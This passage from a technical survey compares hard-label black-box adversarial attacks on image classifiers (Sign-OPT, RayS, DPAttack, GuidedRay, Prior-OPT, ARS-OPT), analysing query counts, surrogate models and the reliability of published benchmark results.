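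With 100 images per attack, the gap between 41.6% and 34% is too small to trust, because it is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 7 percentage points. A single run on 100 images also couldn't give 41.6%, since the result would be a whole percentage. Every other attack in that table has whole percentages, but Boundary Attack's rates, such as 16.6% and 41.6%, would fit a sample of 12, 24 or some other multiple of 12. Cheng and colleagues state that they used the same examples for all attacks, but perhaps some of Boundary Attack's runs didn't finish. If the missing images were unusually hard or easy, both its mean and its success rate would be misleading.

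Different starting points may explain much of the disagreement about ImageNet. Chen and colleagues started all untargeted attacks from the same image, a blend of the original with random noise, and raised the share of noise only until the label changed. After 1,000 queries, Boundary Attack's median distortion was 36.86. In the Sign-OPT paper its mean was still 209.63 after 4,000 queries. Replacing a whole 224 × 224 image with noise typically gives a distortion of about 160, so many of those runs had probably made almost no progress from a very distant start. (Chen and colleagues describe blending as Foolbox's default for Boundary Attack, and the other two papers also took the attack from Foolbox, so the version or settings may have differed.)

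A shared starting point makes it easier to compare how well the attacks search, but it also removes part of the Opt attack, which normally starts from the best of 100 random directions. Testers comparing complete attacks should let each one choose its own start and count the queries this takes. At 20 queries per direction, Opt's choice takes 2,000 queries, which is half of a 4,000-query budget but less than 1% of the 237,342 used in its longest ImageNet runs. The published counts may not include these queries, because Cheng and colleagues reported the same L2 results before they described the 100 directions.

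An attack's settings can matter as much as the choice of attack, even for the full-access reference. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack's average distortion was 0.101 in the Opt paper and 0.25 in the Sign-OPT paper, although both used the same network design with the same accuracy. Sign-OPT's 0.13 is therefore better than the full-access result in its own paper but worse than the one in the Opt paper. A different sample of 100 images is unlikely to account for a factor of 2.5, so the Carlini-Wagner attack in the Sign-OPT paper was probably poorly tuned. A tester who sees a label-only attack beat a full-access one should check that the full-access attack is as strong as it can be before taking the result as a sign of gradient masking.

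Both later papers ran the Opt attack with its public code, in which *batch_attack.py* takes one random direction per gradient estimate instead of 20. Neither paper names the script it used, so Opt's poor results at 20,000 queries may partly reflect this setting. On an ImageNet network used in both Opt's own paper and the Sign-OPT paper, the code nearly reproduces the original results. Interpolating between the results in Opt's paper gives a mean distortion of 4.23 at 160,000 queries, and the Sign-OPT paper reports 4.27.

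Reported query counts can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that the original code for Limited Attack undercounted its queries, and they used a corrected version for their comparison. The counter in *batch_attack.py* also misses one query per distance evaluation. If their ImageNet figures came from that counter and each evaluation took 13 queries, Opt's longest runs would have used about 257,000 queries instead of 237,342. Boundary Attack used 260,797, so Opt would have needed nearly as many queries to reach its smaller distortion.

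## Cutting queries further with surrogates, smaller search spaces and momentum

Sign-OPT needs only one query per random direction, but on a large image each direction gives very little information about the gradient. With 200 sign queries on an ImageNet input of 299 × 299 × 3 numbers, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.02. Newer attacks still minimise the boundary distance g(θ) but save queries by searching without a gradient, drawing random directions from a smaller space, taking directions from another model, or adding momentum.

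### Flipping signs without a gradient

*RayS*, the best-known sign-flipping attack for L∞ tests, starts with +1 in every entry, so the first ray brightens the whole image. It tries flipping the signs in one half of the entries, then in the other half, and then in quarters, eighths and smaller blocks, keeping only the flips that shorten the boundary distance. On CIFAR-10, the search reaches blocks of six numbers after about a thousand flips, most of which take a single query.

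Flipping the signs of a whole block works well when neighbouring pixels should move the same way. Suppose four pixels in a row have weights 2, 1, −1 and −1, and the label switches when the weighted sum of their changes reaches 0.6. If every sign is +1, the weighted sum of the signs is 1 and the boundary is at an L∞ distance of 0.6. Flipping the second half raises the sum to 5 and cuts the distance to 0.12. If the weights are ordered 2, −1, 1, −1, flipping either half doesn't reduce the distance, and the attack makes no progress until it flips single pixels.

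The second order seems to be common among the gradient entries that matter most. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that, among the largest 2% of gradient entries in ImageNet classifiers, the sign stays the same for only about one pixel at a time in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. Its attack, DPAttack, builds its first direction from the image's own frequencies, which takes no queries. It then flips whole runs of equal sign in that pattern instead of fixed halves and quarters. On a ResNet-50, the boundary was at an average L∞ distance of 0.078 along this first direction, compared with 0.518 along RayS's.

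The next table gives success rates for untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images with an L∞ limit of 0.05. ADBA is the attack by Wang and colleagues that compares two directions at a time.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

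The newer attacks mainly save queries at the start, and RayS catches up by 5,000 queries. HopSkipJump gains almost nothing from ten times as many queries, which suggests a problem with its settings. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the success rates after 1,000 queries were 44.5% for RayS, 45.0% for ADBA and 48.5% for the same version of DPAttack. With 200 images, differences this small could be due to chance.

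Sign-flipping attacks are much better suited to L∞ tests than Sign-OPT. Yuan and colleagues tested 1,000 ImageNet images with a limit of 0.03 and found that, after 5,000 queries, RayS had succeeded on 93.4% of them and Sign-OPT on 7.8%. RayS also helps detect gradient masking. On several defences that were new in 2020, it measured robust accuracy up to 28% lower than PGD did, although PGD is a standard gradient attack with full access to the model.

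Changing every pixel equally can waste distortion in L2 tests, because some pixels hardly affect the label. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives an L2 distortion of 1.66, more than ten times the Opt attack's average. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* nevertheless reports that DPAttack succeeds more often and uses fewer queries under L2 limits than the other label-only attacks tested.

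### Reaching a target class

Brightening the whole image often produces a wrong label, but rarely the one the attacker wants. When Yuan and colleagues gave RayS a target class, it succeeded on 38.9% of CIFAR-10 images and on no ImageNet images within 5,000 queries.

The GuidedRay attack starts with an image of the target class, subtracts x0 and keeps only the sign of each difference. Discarding their sizes can make the ray miss the target class. In a scan of 200 distances along each ray, directions derived from target-class images reached the target class 39% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet, compared with 21% and 0.5% for directions derived from images of other classes. GuidedRay therefore creates many variants of the target image by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It tests each variant's direction with a single query, and once a query returns the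 target label, it continues with RayS's block flips.

These are the success rates after 5,000 queries, with each dataset's L∞ limit in the heading. Bounce is a 2024 attack that moves along the boundary.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 (0.03) | CIFAR-100 (0.03) | ImageNet (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 8.0% | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay, one target image | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |
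| GuidedRay, ten target images | 91.1% | 42.8% | 71.4% |

Collecting nine more target images is much easier than sending thousands of queries, and on ImageNet it helped more than changing the attack did. But the ImageNet limit is loose, since it lets every pixel change by a fifth of its range. Adversarial training still stopped nearly all attempts. On a CIFAR-10 model trained this way, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images, and no other attack exceeded 1.3%. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, GuidedRay and RayS performed almost identically.

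The single-query test accepted 47% of the directions derived from ImageNet target images, but the scan of 200 distances found the target class along only 10%. These results are hard to reconcile, because checking one point on a ray should rarely succeed where checking 200 fails. The scan clipped pixels to the valid range, but the printed formula for the single query doesn't, so some of the accepted points may not have been valid images.

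### A smaller space for the random directions

A sign-based gradient estimate is more accurate when the space has fewer dimensions. In one version of their attack, Xu and colleagues draw the random directions from a space of 9,408 dimensions (3 × 56 × 56). Enlarging random 56 × 56 colour patterns to the size of the image would produce such a space. With 200 signs, the cosine between the estimate and the part of the gradient inside this space is 0.12, compared with 0.02 for an estimate of the whole gradient in the full image space.

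A randomly chosen space of this size would not help, because it would contain on average 3.5% of the gradient's squared length, and losing the rest would exactly cancel the gain in accuracy. A smaller space helps only if the gradient is concentrated in it. If it contained half the squared length, the cosine with the full gradient would be 0.08, almost four times what the attacker gets by searching the full space.

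Smooth patterns are a reasonable guess because, in the *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack* experiments, low-frequency noise generally raised the loss more than high-frequency noise in both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. But smooth patterns can't match the signs of the largest gradient entries, which change almost from pixel to pixel.

Searching a smaller space raises the minimum distortion the attack can reach. If the projection of the shortest adversarial perturbation onto that space keeps half its squared length, a search there can't get much below 1.41 times the shortest distance to a flat boundary. A smaller space is therefore most useful when queries are scarce. A tester who searches only smooth patterns may also overestimate the robustness of a model that resists them.

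### Directions from a surrogate model

A surrogate model is a model the attacker has full access to, such as a public classifier trained on the same classes. If its boundary resembles the target model's, the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance should be a much better direction than a random one. The attacker can't compute this gradient by backpropagation, the usual method for networks, because the distance is found by binary search, which isn't differentiable.

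Ma and colleagues avoid the problem with their formula for the gradient of g, which is −∇_θ h divided by ∂h/∂λ at the boundary. Here h(θ, λ) is the surrogate's score for the original class minus its highest other score, at distance λ along θ. The denominator is a negative number, because h falls to zero as the ray reaches the boundary, so the gradient of g points the same way as ∇_θ h and differs only in length. Without querying the target model, the attacker finds the surrogate's boundary along θ by binary search, holds λ fixed there, and computes the gradient of h by backpropagation.

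The calculation has to use the point where the ray meets the surrogate's own boundary, h = 0, because the gradient of g depends on how that surface is tilted there. At any other distance along the ray, the gradient of h describes a different surface, such as h = 1, which may be tilted differently.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the surrogate's score difference is 1.8 − 3a − b. Along the direction (1, 1), scaled to length 1, its boundary is at distance 0.318, and the gradient of h is (−0.318, 0.318). The gradient of the target model's boundary distance is (−0.089, 0.089). The lengths differ, but both gradients show that a should rise and b should fall. In two dimensions, the surrogate's gradient can only point the same way as the target's or the opposite way, because both are perpendicular to θ. With thousands of dimensions, it can point anywhere in between, so the attacker has to decide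 how much weight to give it.

Ma and colleagues propose two answers. Prior-Sign-OPT makes the surrogate's direction one of the q directions in a Sign-OPT estimate, with the same weight as the others. Prior-OPT first combines the random directions into one vector using sign queries. It then measures the slope along that vector and along the surrogate's direction, using a full distance evaluation for each, and weights both by their slopes. If ρ is the cosine between the surrogate's direction and the true gradient, the average squared cosine of the Prior-OPT estimate is

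E[γ²] = ρ² + (1 − ρ²) · (2(q − 2)/π + 1) / (d − 1).

The first term comes from the surrogate and the second from the q − 1 random directions. For q = 200 and d = 3,072, Sign-OPT's formula gives a typical cosine of 0.20.

| Surrogate's cosine ρ | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

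Prior-Sign-OPT makes poor use of a good surrogate because it gives the surrogate's direction the same weight as every other direction. Even with a perfect surrogate, its gradient estimate would have a cosine similarity of only 0.07 with the true gradient, because the estimate would also include 199 useless directions.

The two extra distance evaluations take 26 queries if each takes 13. Sign-OPT could use those queries for more random directions, so the surrogate is worth using only if ρ is above about 0.075 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the threshold is about 0.008. That is four times the typical cosine of a random direction, but a related model should exceed it easily.

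*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) uses a cruder rule for combining the two sources. Its attack, SQBA, follows only the surrogate's gradients until the steps become small, then switches entirely to the estimate from HopSkipJump. This works well with very few queries. Park and colleagues report about five times the success rate of other label-only attacks at 100 and 250 queries. In Ma and colleagues' tests against a vision transformer, SQBA with one surrogate reached a mean distortion of 12.9 after 1,000 queries, compared with 26.5 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates. By 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT was ahead, at 3.6 against 4.5.

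### When surrogates help

Ma and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images per model. The table gives the mean distortion after 10,000 queries for Prior-OPT and for Sign-OPT, which doesn't use a surrogate. ResNet-101 is a convolutional network, and Swin Transformer and GC ViT are vision transformers.

| Target model | No surrogate | 1 surrogate | 2 surrogates | 5 surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
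| ResNet-101 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 9.9 | 9.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| GC ViT | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |

The first surrogate was always ResNet-50. It more than halved the distortion on ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, but hardly helped against Swin Transformer. Adding ConViT, also a transformer, then halved the distortion on Swin Transformer. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture should therefore use surrogates of several kinds.

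A poorly matched surrogate can make the attack worse. With ResNet-50 as its only surrogate, Prior-OPT reached a mean distortion of 5.2 on another vision transformer, ViT, compared with 4.6 for plain Sign-OPT. Prior-OPT was ahead after 2,000 queries but had fallen behind by 5,000. The few extra queries it uses per iteration don't seem enough to explain this.

Targeted attacks have a similar problem. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, the mean distortion was 16.3 for Sign-OPT, 18.0 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates and 10.8 for Prior-Sign-OPT with the same two. Perhaps a heavily weighted surrogate keeps moving θ towards the same local minimum, while equal weights make it easier for the random directions to move it elsewhere.

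Surrogates can also supply the starting direction. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on a surrogate and used the resulting change to the image as the first θ. On Inception-v4, this cut Prior-OPT's distortion after 2,000 queries from 18.1 to 12.2. After 10,000 queries, however, distortion was slightly higher, at 4.5 instead of 4.0, so a better start evidently doesn't always lead to the best minimum.

### Momentum and a look-ahead point

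The momentum attack by Xu and colleagues, ARS-OPT, keeps a second vector m alongside θ. The vector m starts equal to θ and accumulates the steps, so that random errors in the estimates partly cancel while a consistent slope builds up. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Form the look-ahead direction θ̃ = (1 − μ)θ + μm, where μ is a number between 0 and 1.
2. Measure g(θ̃), combine q sign queries around θ̃ into a vector v of length 1, and measure the slope s along v.
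3. Set θ to θ̃ − (s/L̂)v, and move m in the same direction by a separately calculated amount.

The attacker has to choose the constant L̂, an upper limit on how quickly the gradient of g changes. The printed algorithm takes a fixed step of 1/L̂ times the estimate, whereas Sign-OPT uses a line search. Skipping the search uses perhaps 65 fewer queries per iteration but makes the attack depend on a good choice of L̂. On a flat boundary, with θ scaled to length 1, the best L̂ equals the current distance to the boundary, so a value that suits a distance of 47 makes steps about five times too short once the distance has fallen to 9.

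Xu and colleagues call the version with surrogates PARS-OPT. Like Prior-OPT, it weights the surrogates' directions by their slopes. It also measures how well those directions match the gradient at both θ and θ̃, which takes more distance evaluations.

### The ImageNet comparison

Xu and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images on two models, Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer, and compared their attacks with 13 others. In targeted attacks, the target was the next class in the list, and every attack started from the same image of that class. The table gives the mean L2 distortion for some of the attacks. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that searches a smaller space.

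| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 10,000 | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| ARS-OPT, smaller space | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 | 18.33 |
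| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

ARS-OPT on its own doesn't always beat Sign-OPT. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, it was slightly worse at every budget from 4,000 queries up. On Swin Transformer, its distortion was 27% lower than Sign-OPT's in untargeted attacks and 65% lower in targeted ones. Xu and colleagues credit the look-ahead direction with making the search more stable and less likely to stop at a local minimum. Sign-OPT does seem to have got stuck in the targeted attacks on Swin Transformer, since even HopSkipJump did much better there.

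The smaller space helped in all four tests, and no attack in the full comparison beat the smaller-space version of ARS-OPT in targeted attacks at the final budget. Much of the benefit comes from the space itself. QEBA, which has no momentum, did better than the smaller-space ARS-OPT at every untargeted budget on Inception-v4. The comparison doesn't include Sign-OPT in the same smaller space, so it doesn't show how much the rest of ARS-OPT adds there.

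Using two surrogates gave the lowest distortion on both models in untargeted attacks. Adding surrogates to the smaller-space attack was less useful. It reduced the untargeted distortion after 10,000 queries from 3.92 to 3.45 on Inception-v4, but raised the targeted distortion on Swin Transformer from 3.79 to 4.80.

Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classifies an image by picking the class description that fits best. An attack succeeded if it brought the distortion below √(0.001d). This threshold is much looser than the ImageNet threshold of 3.0 in the Sign-OPT paper, and allows a typical change of 8 of the 255 levels per pixel value. The results are for untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries.

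| Attack on CLIP | Mean distortion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 35.71 | 19.4% |
| ARS-OPT | 24.02 | 30.7% |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 10.43 | 73.4% |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 8.38 | 78.8% |

Here the surrogates accounted for most of the improvement, even though they were ordinary ImageNet classifiers and CLIP learned from images and text. PARS-OPT had a slightly lower success rate than Prior-OPT at 2,000 and 4,000 queries, but a higher one at larger query counts.

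The Opt attack is not among the 13 baselines, Ma and colleagues' 11, Yuan and colleagues' five or the attacks in the DPAttack tests, so these comparisons place it only indirectly, through Sign-OPT. The two ImageNet comparisons by Ma, Xu and their colleagues do not confirm each other, because the second paper probably reuses runs from the first. The groups share several members, and their results for Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump agree to every digit that both papers print.

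### How much can momentum explain?

Xu and colleagues prove a 1/T² convergence rate, but only for an idealised version of the algorithm and only when g is convex, which is impossible unless g is constant. Even if g were convex, we could infer almost nothing about the experiments from the theorem, because its bound also depends on the number of dimensions.

Let K = d/(2(q − 1)/π + 1), which is about 2,100 for Inception-v4 with q = 200. Choosing the theorem's free parameter as favourably as possible, the guaranteed gap to the best distance after T iterations is at best the starting gap divided by

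1 + T²/(4K²).

With 10,000 queries, the attack can complete at most 50 iterations. The guaranteed reduction is then 0.014%. Halving the gap would take about 4,200 iterations, or 840,000 queries. Changing q makes little difference, because using more directions per iteration makes K smaller but leaves fewer iterations.

Under the update rules, each step moves m by 1/(μK) times as much as it moves θ, and the look-ahead direction then multiplies m by μ. An earlier step therefore adds about 1/K of its length to each later look-ahead direction. Over 50 iterations on Inception-v4, these additions total about 1% of the distance θ moves. On Swin Transformer, whose inputs are smaller, they total about 2% after 10,000 queries and 4% after 20,000. The share could be larger if the algorithm's cap on gradient length often shortens the steps in θ, because the cap doesn't apply to m.

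If the code follows the printed formulas, momentum is therefore unlikely to explain a 65% reduction in distortion. Unlike Sign-OPT, ARS-OPT also uses a fixed step instead of a line search and scales each step by a measured slope. Either change could have kept the search from getting stuck. Running ARS-OPT with μ set to zero would separate these effects from momentum. Momentum is more likely to matter in the smaller space, where K falls to about 74 and the additions from earlier steps could amount to a third of the distance θ travels within 10,000 queries.
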